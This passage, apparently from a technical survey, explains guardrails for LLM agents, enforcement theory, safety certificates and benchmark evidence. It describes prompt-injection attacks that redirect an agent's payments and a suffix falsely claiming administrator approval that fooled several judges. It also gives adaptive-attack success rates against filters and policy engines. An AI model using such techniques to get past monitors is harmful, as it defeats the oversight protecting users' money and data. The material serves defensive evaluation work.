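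Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a secret may be released depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each send. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) automates part of this decision. Its software lists every record that may have influenced the agent, and a model compares the outgoing text with those records. The model can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies. It could approve Omar's note to the recruiter after finding no salaries in it. However, the release then depends on a model's judgment, which lacks the certainty of a fixed label check.

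### Data-loss prevention for agents

CaMeL and FIDES require a company to label its data and use an agent built around variables. Security vendors are instead adapting DLP to the agents companies already have. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* reports that Bedrock Data's Agent DLP connects to coding agents, gateways and other software that runs agents. Agent DLP infers the business purpose of the user's request and compares the agent's actions with that purpose and with the company's policy. If sensitive data is at risk, it can alert the security team, mask the data or block the action.

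The product is also meant to catch exposure that builds up over a session. In one example, an agent collects a person's name, date of birth and medical diagnosis in separate steps, and Agent DLP masks one of the three so that they never appear together. Bedrock Data, the vendor, says authorised work continues uninterrupted and the checks add minimal delay. The announcement supports these claims with customer endorsements but gives no miss rate or false-block rate.

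Unlike older DLP, Agent DLP takes the user's task into account. It could also let Omar's note to the recruiter through without any hidden variables, because the note contains no sensitive data. But it can infer the wrong purpose, and it may miss sensitive content that has been reworded. If the agent told the recruiter that "our engineers earn about a tenth less than the market", the sentence would reveal information from the salary file without stating anyone's salary. An IFC label would still apply to the sentence, because the model had read the file.

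### Masking and row-level access

Controls inside the database affect how strict the labels have to be. Snowflake recommends masking or restricting sensitive information before it reaches a model's response. It also advises companies to make fewer copies of their data, since each copy needs its own policies. For Omar's comparison, the agent needs pay by job and grade but no names. If the database masked the names, the company might allow more people to read the result, and fewer of the agent's later emails would fail the secrecy check.

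Row-level access, which limits a user or agent to particular records in a table, helps in a similar way. If Priya's agent could open only the record for the customer on the current ticket, the other Novak's account details would never mix with Jana's. Without that limit, a model that had read both records could write only to people cleared to see both, so it could not write to either customer.

Masking doesn't work when the task needs the hidden value. For example, an agent can't send an email to a masked address. Masking can also leave sensitive data exposed. If only one person in the company holds a particular job, a table listing pay by job reveals her salary even if her name is masked. Somebody therefore has to decide who may read the masked table, as with any other release of secret data.

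## What a guardrail can guarantee in theory

Policy engines, label checks and model judges must all decide whether to allow an action before it runs, using only the information available then. Computer scientists were studying the limits of such decisions long before language-model agents existed. They can say exactly which policies a guardrail can enforce when it applies fixed rules to reliable facts. Model judges make mistakes, so the theory offers only probabilistic guarantees for them, under assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

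### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies whose violations show after finitely many steps and can't be undone by anything that happens later. If P is the set of acceptable runs, then for every run σ outside P there must be a step *i* such that

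σ[..*i*] followed by τ is outside P, for every continuation τ

where σ[..*i*] is the run up to step *i*. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and a violation shows at the first send after that. Ordinary access control is a safety property too.

The limit exists because the monitor has no information about the future. Stopping a run rules out every way it could have continued, so stopping is correct only if all of those continuations are unacceptable.

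Two common security goals fall outside this class. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property because, however long someone has waited, the resource might become free at the next step. The absence of information leaks is not one either, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the program would have produced with a different secret, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading.

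A designer can always choose a stricter policy, because any monitor that enforces it also enforces the original. The strictest policy blocks every action, which makes it useless, and blocking everything comes up again as a solution with model judges.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property either. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider's proof also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. If a program can send messages in a way that the monitor doesn't classify as sending, the guarantee doesn't cover those messages.

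### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) extended monitors so that they could hold back or insert actions as well as stop the program. Such a monitor, called an edit automaton, must be *sound*, so that its output obeys the policy, and *transparent*, so that it preserves the meaning of runs that were already acceptable.

In one example from the research on edit automata, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. If a customer takes apples first, a monitor that can only stop the program must either allow it, and risk the customer never paying, or stop the program, and risk blocking a valid purchase. An edit automaton delays the taking until the customer pays, then lets both actions through.

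For programs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any policy that judges each run on its own, by holding back the program's actions until the sequence so far is acceptable. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, edit automata can enforce policies under which a run may stop complying, as long as it always returns to compliance. These policies include every safety property and some others.

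Edit automata get their extra power from delaying actions. Ligatti and colleagues also proved that if a monitor must let each acceptable action through before considering the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. They consider this requirement the right standard for most interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. Agents usually need this too. A guardrail could hold an email for an hour, but it can't hold back a database search and still give the agent the records it needs to continue.

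### Payments that cannot be recalled

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) applies these ideas to agents. Its guardrail is a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each tool call before it runs, and a call cannot be reversed once it has run. The first theorem covers a gate that receives correct facts. Such a gate can enforce a policy without interfering with any acceptable run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's rule language can recognise whether the run so far is acceptable. The gate does this by tracking the run and blocking only calls that would break the policy.

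A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions. The gate stores a total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. The date has to come from a trusted clock, not from the agent.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" does not meet the first condition. Blocking a proposed payment would interfere with a run in which the confirmation was going to arrive, while allowing it risks sending money that is never confirmed. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide on each call immediately. Letting the gate replace calls, or adding a human reviewer who never makes a mistake, can make blocks less disruptive but doesn't extend what the gate can enforce.

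A company can often enforce a similar rule about what has already happened instead. It could require the confirmation before the payment, much as LeanGuard can require a customer's consent before an exchange. It could also block all further payments until somebody confirms the last one. Schneider describes a rule of this second type, under which a seller who has taken a customer's money may take no action except to deliver the service. The seller could still fail to deliver, because a monitor that only stops actions can't force a delivery.

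The condition that the facts must be correct excludes policies that depend on what a text means. One of Ray's examples is a ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients. Enforcing it requires a fallible judge to recognise personal data in free text.

### Which rules software can check in advance

Before using a set of rules, a company may want to know whether the rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can rise and fall without limit, and can test whether each is zero. Such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering the question would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible. A gate can still enforce these rules on each call.

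Automatic analysis is possible for a more restricted language, in which counters only go up, each recipient has separate counters, and rules compare counters only with fixed numbers. A counter's exact value stops mattering once it passes its cap, and checking one recipient is enough to find out whether payments to any recipient could break a rule. The analysis therefore has a finite number of cases to check, although this may still take very long in the worst case. The restricted language can express spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending once the user has withdrawn permission.

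Dogwood's history rules are harder to analyse than Cedar's standard rules, which keep no state. A limit per calendar day would fit Ray's restricted language, but a rolling 24-hour total would not, because the total falls as old refunds drop out of the window. Ray's proof therefore does not cover the rolling limit, but this does not show that the limit is impossible to analyse.

### The frontier between misses and false blocks

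When a judge is fallible, the theory asks how few acceptable actions it can block for a given miss rate. Suppose that everything the judge can observe about outgoing emails sorts them into three groups:

| What the judge can observe | Share of harmful emails | Share of acceptable emails |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data sent to an unknown address | 70% | 2% |
| Customer data sent to a known customer | 25% | 18% |
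| No customer data | 5% | 80% |

The gate should start with the group where harmful emails are most overrepresented. Blocking only this first group gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 2%. Blocking the second group as well lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. Blocking the first group and a random half of the second would give a miss rate of 17.5% and a false-block rate of 11%. Bringing the miss rate to zero would require blocking every email.

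These combinations form a frontier, and no rule based on the same three groups can do better. Ray's second theorem generalizes this, using a statistical result Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. The best rule ranks cases by how much more likely the observation is for a harmful action than for an acceptable one, and blocks the highest-ranked cases first.

Priya's email to the wrong Novak belongs to the second group, along with many correct summaries. A second prompt, a vote or a different threshold can't distinguish the email from those summaries if it uses the same observations. The gate needs new information, such as which customer's record the agent has just opened. More information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may still perform worse with a longer prompt.

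The limit depends on what information the wrapper receives. If it receives only one judge's score, it can't beat the frontier for that score, but a second judge reading the same email might add useful information. Ray measured this with AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random acceptable one. The average score of three judges had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three alone. Ray did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

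Another of Ray's experiments shows that a judge can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. The experiment used 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo, with identical actions and wording within each pair. The instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance. When Ray also supplied the instruction's source, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest. A judge with half a billion parameters gave both calls the same score in every pair.

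A company also needs to know where on the frontier a judge will operate. Ray scored 132 AgentDojo instructions with 23 judges and found AUCs from 0.66 to 0.86, with no consistent advantage for larger models. Three judges had AUCs of about 0.81 but performed differently when they had to keep false blocks rare. A useful requirement would therefore limit both error rates, such as a miss rate of at most 5% with a false-block rate of at most 10%. On these instructions, Llama Guard 3 had a miss rate of 46% and a false-block rate of 10%. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so the results don't show how well they would do with full context.

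### From one action to a whole task

Misses add up over a long task, just as false blocks do. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *b* the miss rate and *H* the number of steps. The probability that at least one harmful action gets through is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*

If 1% of proposals are harmful and the judge misses 5% of those, each step has a 0.05% chance of causing harm. Over 100 steps, *R* is about 4.9%, and over 1,000 steps it is about 39%. If an attacker made every proposal harmful, *R* would reach about 40% in ten steps. To keep *R* below 1% over 100 steps with *q* at 1%, the judge could miss only about 1% of harmful proposals.

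The formula assumes that the steps are independent, that *q* and *b* stay the same, and that a block doesn't affect later proposals. Real errors often cluster. If the 1% of harmful proposals all came from one run in every hundred, in which an attacker had completely taken over the agent, at most 1% of 100-step runs could cause harm, instead of 4.9%, with the same *q* and *b*. Clustering can't raise the risk above *H* × *q* × *b*, or 5% in this example, as long as the averages stay the same. But blocking can change the averages, because an agent may respond to a block by trying something else.

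### Why recorded runs cannot settle performance

Companies often have logs of agents working without a guardrail, but scoring those logs to calculate what a gate would have achieved can give the wrong answer. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems. In one simple case, the first action in both systems is harmful half the time, and the judge can't tell when. If the first action goes through, the second is always harmless. If the first action is blocked, the agent in system A proposes a harmless action next, while the agent in system B proposes one that is again harmful half the time.

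The logs from the two systems look the same, because nobody blocked anything while recording them. To prevent all harm, both gates must block the first action, which is acceptable in half the runs. System A's gate can then let the second action through, but system B's gate must block that too. On average, system B's gate wrongly blocks one acceptable action per run, compared with 0.5 for system A's. Collecting more logs would not help, because they don't show how either agent responds to a block.

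If a company could specify how its agent responds to being blocked, it could calculate the best gate. Ray analyzes a small model in which a blocked agent gets one more try. The second proposal always receives the same score, but it is harmful 60% of the time after a high-scoring first proposal and 2% after a low-scoring one. With the risk limited to 5% per run, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks 0.55 acceptable actions on average. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best gate with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. No comparable model exists for the agents in AgentDojo, so Ray had to run them again with gates in place.

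In these closed-loop tests, an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model faced injected instructions in 949 episodes per condition. The gate blocked calls that scored at or above its threshold, and the agent then continued.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate (7B judge, threshold 0.7) | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
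| Heavier gate (3B judge, threshold 0.5) | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The heavier gate stopped most attacks, but blocking 78% of calls at random would probably have stopped many too. Its interference with ordinary work is clearest in the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate interfered little, but its overall reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

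Scores on fixed items did not predict these results well. For banking instructions, Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the 3B judge. As a gate on banking tasks, Gemma reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 at its strictest setting, while the 3B judge reduced them to zero. The 3B judge probably stopped more attacks mainly because it blocked 91% of calls, compared with 35% for Gemma.

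Ray also reran the 389 episodes from the three areas where attacks could succeed and compared individual cases. In this comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the heavier gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.

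### A statistical safety certificate

A company can obtain a limited guarantee for a fallible judge without knowing how its scores are distributed. It collects *n* examples of harmful actions, has the judge score them, and chooses the largest risk per task that it will accept, δ. For tasks of *H* steps, it then calculates

*k* = (*n* + 1) × δ / *H*, rounded down

and sets the blocking threshold at the *k*th-lowest score. With 99 examples, a 5% target and one-step tasks, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example.

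This works because a new harmful action, when ranked with the 99 examples, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It gets through only if it ranks in the lowest five, which has a probability of at most 5%. For longer tasks, the calculation divides the permitted risk among the steps so that their risks add up to less than δ.

The main assumption is *exchangeability*: the harmful examples and the harmful actions the agent will propose later are like random draws from the same pool. Examples from banking would not support a certificate for an agent that manages files. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples and future tasks, so the miss rate for a particular type of harm could be higher than 5%.

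With too few examples, the gate may have to block everything to meet the certificate. Ray's AgentDojo set contained 35 harmful instructions, and each test used about half of them to set the threshold. With 17 examples and a 5% target, the calculation gives 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. That leaves no score at which the gate can safely allow actions, so it had to block everything with all 23 judges. Even an excellent judge would have had the same result. Avoiding this at a 5% target takes at least 19 examples for one-step tasks and 399 for 20-step tasks. If the threshold is set using whole runs, longer tasks don't need more examples, but the recorded runs must be representative of future ones.

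A 10% target allowed the gate to use a threshold. With so few examples, *k* was 1, so the harmful instruction that looked most innocent determined the threshold. Gemma 2 9B then missed only 1% of harmful instructions, but it also blocked 78% of acceptable ones. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of harmful instructions, but the upper limit of the uncertainty range was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it had met the target.

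Guardrails wrongly blocked a much smaller share of acceptable calls on a separate set of 60 tool calls, where the harmful actions were easier to recognise. At the 10% target, a 7B judge missed 6.4% of harmful calls and wrongly blocked 3% of acceptable ones. Whether a certificate is practical therefore depends heavily on how easy it is to recognise harmful actions among the company's own tool calls, as well as on how many harmful examples the company can collect.

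### What an attack does to the certificate

An attacker can break the exchangeability assumption by changing the text that the judge reads. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, Ray's bound on the risk per task becomes

*R* ≤ δ + *H*η

For a 20-step task with a 5% target, an increase of two percentage points per step raises the limit from 5% to 45%. The certificate may still be mathematically correct for ordinary mistakes, but it gives little protection against a deliberate attack.

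Ray tested one simple attack by ending each of the 35 harmful instructions with a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. Two of these judges, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer harmful instructions with the claim than without it.

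A company could compensate by setting a stricter target, but only if it knew the largest increase that any permitted change could cause. For 20 steps and a 5% target, that increase would have to be less than 0.25 percentage points. Testing particular suffixes can't establish such a limit, because an attacker might find a more effective suffix, and Ray lists how to verify the limit as an open problem. If attackers can make harmful actions score the same as any acceptable action, a gate that catches every harmful action has to block all the acceptable ones too.

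The suffix has no effect on a payment cap, because the cap depends on the recipient, the amount and the day's total. Ray therefore recommends using fixed rules for decisions that reliable facts can settle, and using judges only for the rest.

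## What benchmark and attack tests find

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare agents and guardrails. For agents, it usually includes a simulated workplace, with software standing in for the mail server, the bank or the customer database. Researchers can run the same task with and without a guardrail and plant an attack in a known place, neither of which is possible with incident reports. However, benchmark results hold only for the simulated workplace and the attacks that the researchers tried.

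### One run on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard benchmark for prompt injection, simulates four workplaces: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, calendar and files. Each has 11 to 28 tools, invented data, user tasks and attacker goals.

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". One attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. A test that combines the two has three stages:

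1. Software fills the bank with accounts, payments and files, and inserts the attacker's text into something the agent will read, such as the bill.
2. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it gives a final answer. The guardrail under test checks its work along the way.
3. Fixed code inspects the bank's final state and the agent's output. One function checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether it sent money to the attacker.

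Debenedetti and colleagues score the runs with code because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead an AI model that scores it. The two checks produce three measures:

- **Task success without attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- **Task success under attack** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
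- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo does not label individual tool calls as acceptable or harmful, so it gives no false-block rate. Wrong blocks show up only as lost tasks, which can also result from the agent's own mistakes. Counting wrong blocks directly requires labelled actions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a check of this kind. A set of rules blocked all 6 prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but missed 2 actions chosen to expose known blind spots. In the same study's full runs, agents recovered from every block during an attack and finished the user's task. In two runs, a guardrail blocked a legitimate upload, and the agent did not complete the task in either.

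Delay also needs its own measurement, either in seconds or in extra calls to a model.

### What AgentDojo's scores can hide

A low attack success rate may be due mostly to the agent rather than the guardrail. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no guardrail, so any guardrail tested on that model with that attack would look excellent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly notes that when an attack on a web-browsing agent is not completed, the defence did not necessarily stop it. A guardrail's score is therefore informative only when compared with the same agent's score without the guardrail.

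The scoring can also count an attack as successful when the guardrail worked. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), AgentDojo recorded 69 successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs under a policy based on information-flow control. In 23 of these 69 runs, the agent attempted the attacker's tool calls and the policy denied every one. In the other 46, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its final answer, which involved no tool call that the policy could have stopped.

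AgentDojo also tests only one user task at a time, so it does not cover an attack stored in the agent's memory that takes effect during a later task. It is not designed to measure accidents such as Priya's misaddressed email. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer workflows, for example in shopping and software development, and includes helpful instructions from third parties. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the benchmark tests whether a guardrail can keep an agent safe without stopping legitimate work. A guardrail that treats every instruction in a document as an attack would do badly on AgentDyn.

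### Customer service on τ²-bench

τ²-bench covers some of the mistakes that AgentDojo leaves out. Its agents work in customer service and must follow a written company policy, and no outsider plants instructions. An AI model plays the customer. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom company where the customer has tools too, so the agent must explain what to do and cannot simply do it. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

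A run passes only if the database ends in the right state and every required statement about the conversation is true. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse something. A guardrail that blocked every change to the database could do well on these tasks while making the agent fail the other 26, so testers should report results for the two groups separately.

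The benchmark is still hard for fairly recent models. In Kang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 without a guardrail reliably completed fewer than half of the airline tasks and fewer than a fifth of the telecom tasks. The standard score doesn't record whether an agent skipped steps the policy requires.

Models do not reliably judge policy compliance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators with human labels on τ²-bench runs. Their weighted agreement with the labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while a rule that called every run compliant scored 0.688. The human annotators gave the same label only 65% to 74% of the time. Differences of a few percentage points in judged compliance, such as the one between runs with and without LeanGuard, are therefore weak evidence.

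### ATBench tests reviewers of finished runs

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read the whole record of a completed agent run and decide whether the run was safe. The benchmark does not run an agent itself. It has 1,000 generated records, 503 of safe runs and 497 of unsafe ones. The records average nine turns, and in some of them a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Software and AI models filtered the records, and human reviewers then checked the labels on all of them.

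The published precision and recall figures imply these error rates:

| Reviewer | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 18% |
| AgentDoG, a specialised guard model | 11% | 61% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score of the models tested, 0.77, but a company could not rely on it alone to screen ordinary work. If 1% of the company's runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of GPT-5.4's alarms would be correct. It also identified where the risk came from in only a third of the unsafe runs.

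Li and colleagues present ATBench as a test of models that evaluate completed runs. Deciding before an action, as some guardrails must, is harder. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in step six, and a tool reports in step seven that the folder held the only copy of a contract. A reviewer of the finished run can use that report, but a guardrail must decide before the deletion, without it. ATBench labels each run as a whole and does not mark the step where it became unsafe, so a high score doesn't show that a model would have flagged the danger in time.

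Scores on ATBench also depend on the format of a guard model's training data. Pham and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, answers, conversations and agent logs. Its F1 score on ATBench was 57 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than that of the model they started from, and close to GPT-5.2's. A larger model trained to detect policy violations did well on a benchmark for that task but failed on ATBench.

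### RAIL Guard's four conditions

RAIL Guard is a model judge that can send a blocked agent back to revise its plan. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested it on 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which actions were unsafe. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) ran each scenario under four conditions, for a total of 1,600 runs per condition.

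| Condition | Unsafe execution rate | p-value compared with no guardrail | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | | |
| Screening the agent's text | 8.1% | 0.060 | 2.0% |
| Checking each call before it runs | 7.7% | 0.027 | 2.2% |
| Checking calls and repairing the plan | 7.1% | 0.007 | 1.7% |

Checking calls before they run reduced unsafe actions. Adding plan repair brought the total reduction to a third, the largest in the experiment, but about two-thirds of the unsafe actions still happened. The experiment does not show which guardrail is best, because the difference between screening text and checking calls could easily be chance (p = 0.744), and so could the further gain from plan repair (p = 0.614). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two guardrails compared were equally effective.

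Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Screening text reduced Claude's unsafe rate from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking its tool calls reduced it only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency not to make a tool call when it has refused in its text. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, checking calls worked better than screening text. The effect of plan repair also varied by type of work. The unsafe rate fell to zero for health records but only from 21.5% to 16.5% for system administration.

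Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The unsafe rates for individual models are all exact multiples of 1 in 250, and several are impossible with 400 runs, even allowing for rounding. For example, Gemini's rate without a guardrail is 9.6%, which matches 24 runs out of 250, but 38 out of 400 would be 9.5% and 39 would be 9.75%. The rates therefore seem to be based on about 1,000 runs per condition. The text gives task completion as 70% to 71% in all four conditions, but a figure caption gives 34% to 38%. Both ranges suggest that the guardrails reduce task completion only slightly, although the paper comes from RAIL Guard's own developer and nobody else has reported repeating the experiment.

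### Attackers who respond to the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks, but Ma and colleagues report that most tests of defences use the attack text supplied with a benchmark. Such tests measure resistance to known wording. A real attacker can reword an attack after it fails, and adaptive tests are designed to reproduce this.

The best-known adaptive study covers 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 participants. The attackers had large resources, and the researchers chose the method most likely to succeed against each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive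 attack, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which change the agent's prompt | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a text filter | Not given here | 71% |

On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not exploit scoring errors. They tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences was a policy engine or a label-tracking system, so the study gives no evidence about those designs.

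Ma and colleagues retested ten defences in 2026 with a much weaker attacker. It never learns which defence is in place, can observe only which attempts succeed, and has six rounds to improve its text. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, an older model that is easy to mislead, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Text filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
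| DataFilter | Text filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Text filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, partly decided by a model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so the filters still helped. But even without an attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut task success by a quarter to a half on every model tested. DRIFT lowered it by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

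Newer agents did better in some of these tests. On Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive attacks against DRIFT succeeded only 1.5% of the time. But those attacks ran for six rounds, and a more persistent attacker can get much further. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave attackers up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent. A detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but it reduced the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt only from 93.6% to 84.2%. The average number of attempts rose from about 10 to 17, which could give a company more time to notice an attack.

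The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves for outside content to decide. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document required. A company whose staff often write "deal with the requests in this inbox" should expect a higher attack success rate than the benchmark average.

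### The Progent policy engine under attack

Like AgentCore, Progent checks each tool call against fixed rules, but Progent's rules are written for each task by a language model, which can update them as the agent works. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested whether attacking the rule-writing model would get more harmful calls through. They used three of AgentDojo's workplaces and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran everything three times.

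| Workplace | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent kept the attack success rate low, but it was tested against only one attack template. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that their changes to the template may also have made it less persuasive to the agent, in which case the low rate partly reflects a weak attack. No attack succeeded in the office tests even without Progent, so those results can't show whether it works. Without them, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. The study used only eight user tasks per workplace, has not been peer reviewed, and comes from a company that builds its own security tools on the same approach.

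Ma and colleagues used a stronger attacker, and their results support the finding. Their adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence, and Progent reduced task success by at most seven percentage points. The two tests make it plausible that fixed rules on actions withstand adaptive attacks better than filters meant to recognise malicious text. They do not establish how well Progent would withstand an attacker with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used. Narisetty and colleagues say the next thing to test is an attack that stays within the agent's permitted actions.

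Protection also had larger drawbacks in this setup. With Progent, task success under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Part of the drop in task success may come from using the same small model to write the rules.

### Reading a result of zero failures

Several guardrails have reported no failures at all. This does not mean that the true failure rate is zero. If the rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

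(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation is slightly too high for small *n*:

| Result | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong blocks among 14 hand-picked actions | 21% | 19% |
| No switch to another unsafe call in RAIL Guard's 31 plan revisions | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| No successful attacks in 629 runs, as with one version of CaMeL | 0.48% | 0.48% |

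By this rule, a company needs about 300 independent tests without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

The tests are often not independent. AgentDojo's original 629 attack cases combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, and a guardrail that recognises one goal will probably recognise it in many combinations. If only the 27 goals counted as separate tests, the bound would be about 11%. The effective number of tests is between 27 and 629. Later versions have more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), but more combinations of the same few goals would add less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

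Repeating a scenario provides little evidence about untested ones. If a company runs ten scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures, the 1,000 runs support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for those ten scenarios. For untested scenarios, the company has only ten tests, and the bound is 26%. Similarly, Narisetty and colleagues' three repeats show that their result is stable, but not that it would hold for other tasks.

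Results for repeated attacks show the same dependence. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed many times in others.

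The 3/*n* rule is also valid only if future cases resemble the test cases. An attacker looks for cases the test missed, so even 3,000 clean runs with one attack template do not put an upper bound on the success rate of another template. For deliberate attacks, a company learns more from a result that specifies the attacker's knowledge, number of attempts and budget.

### A company's own tools and data

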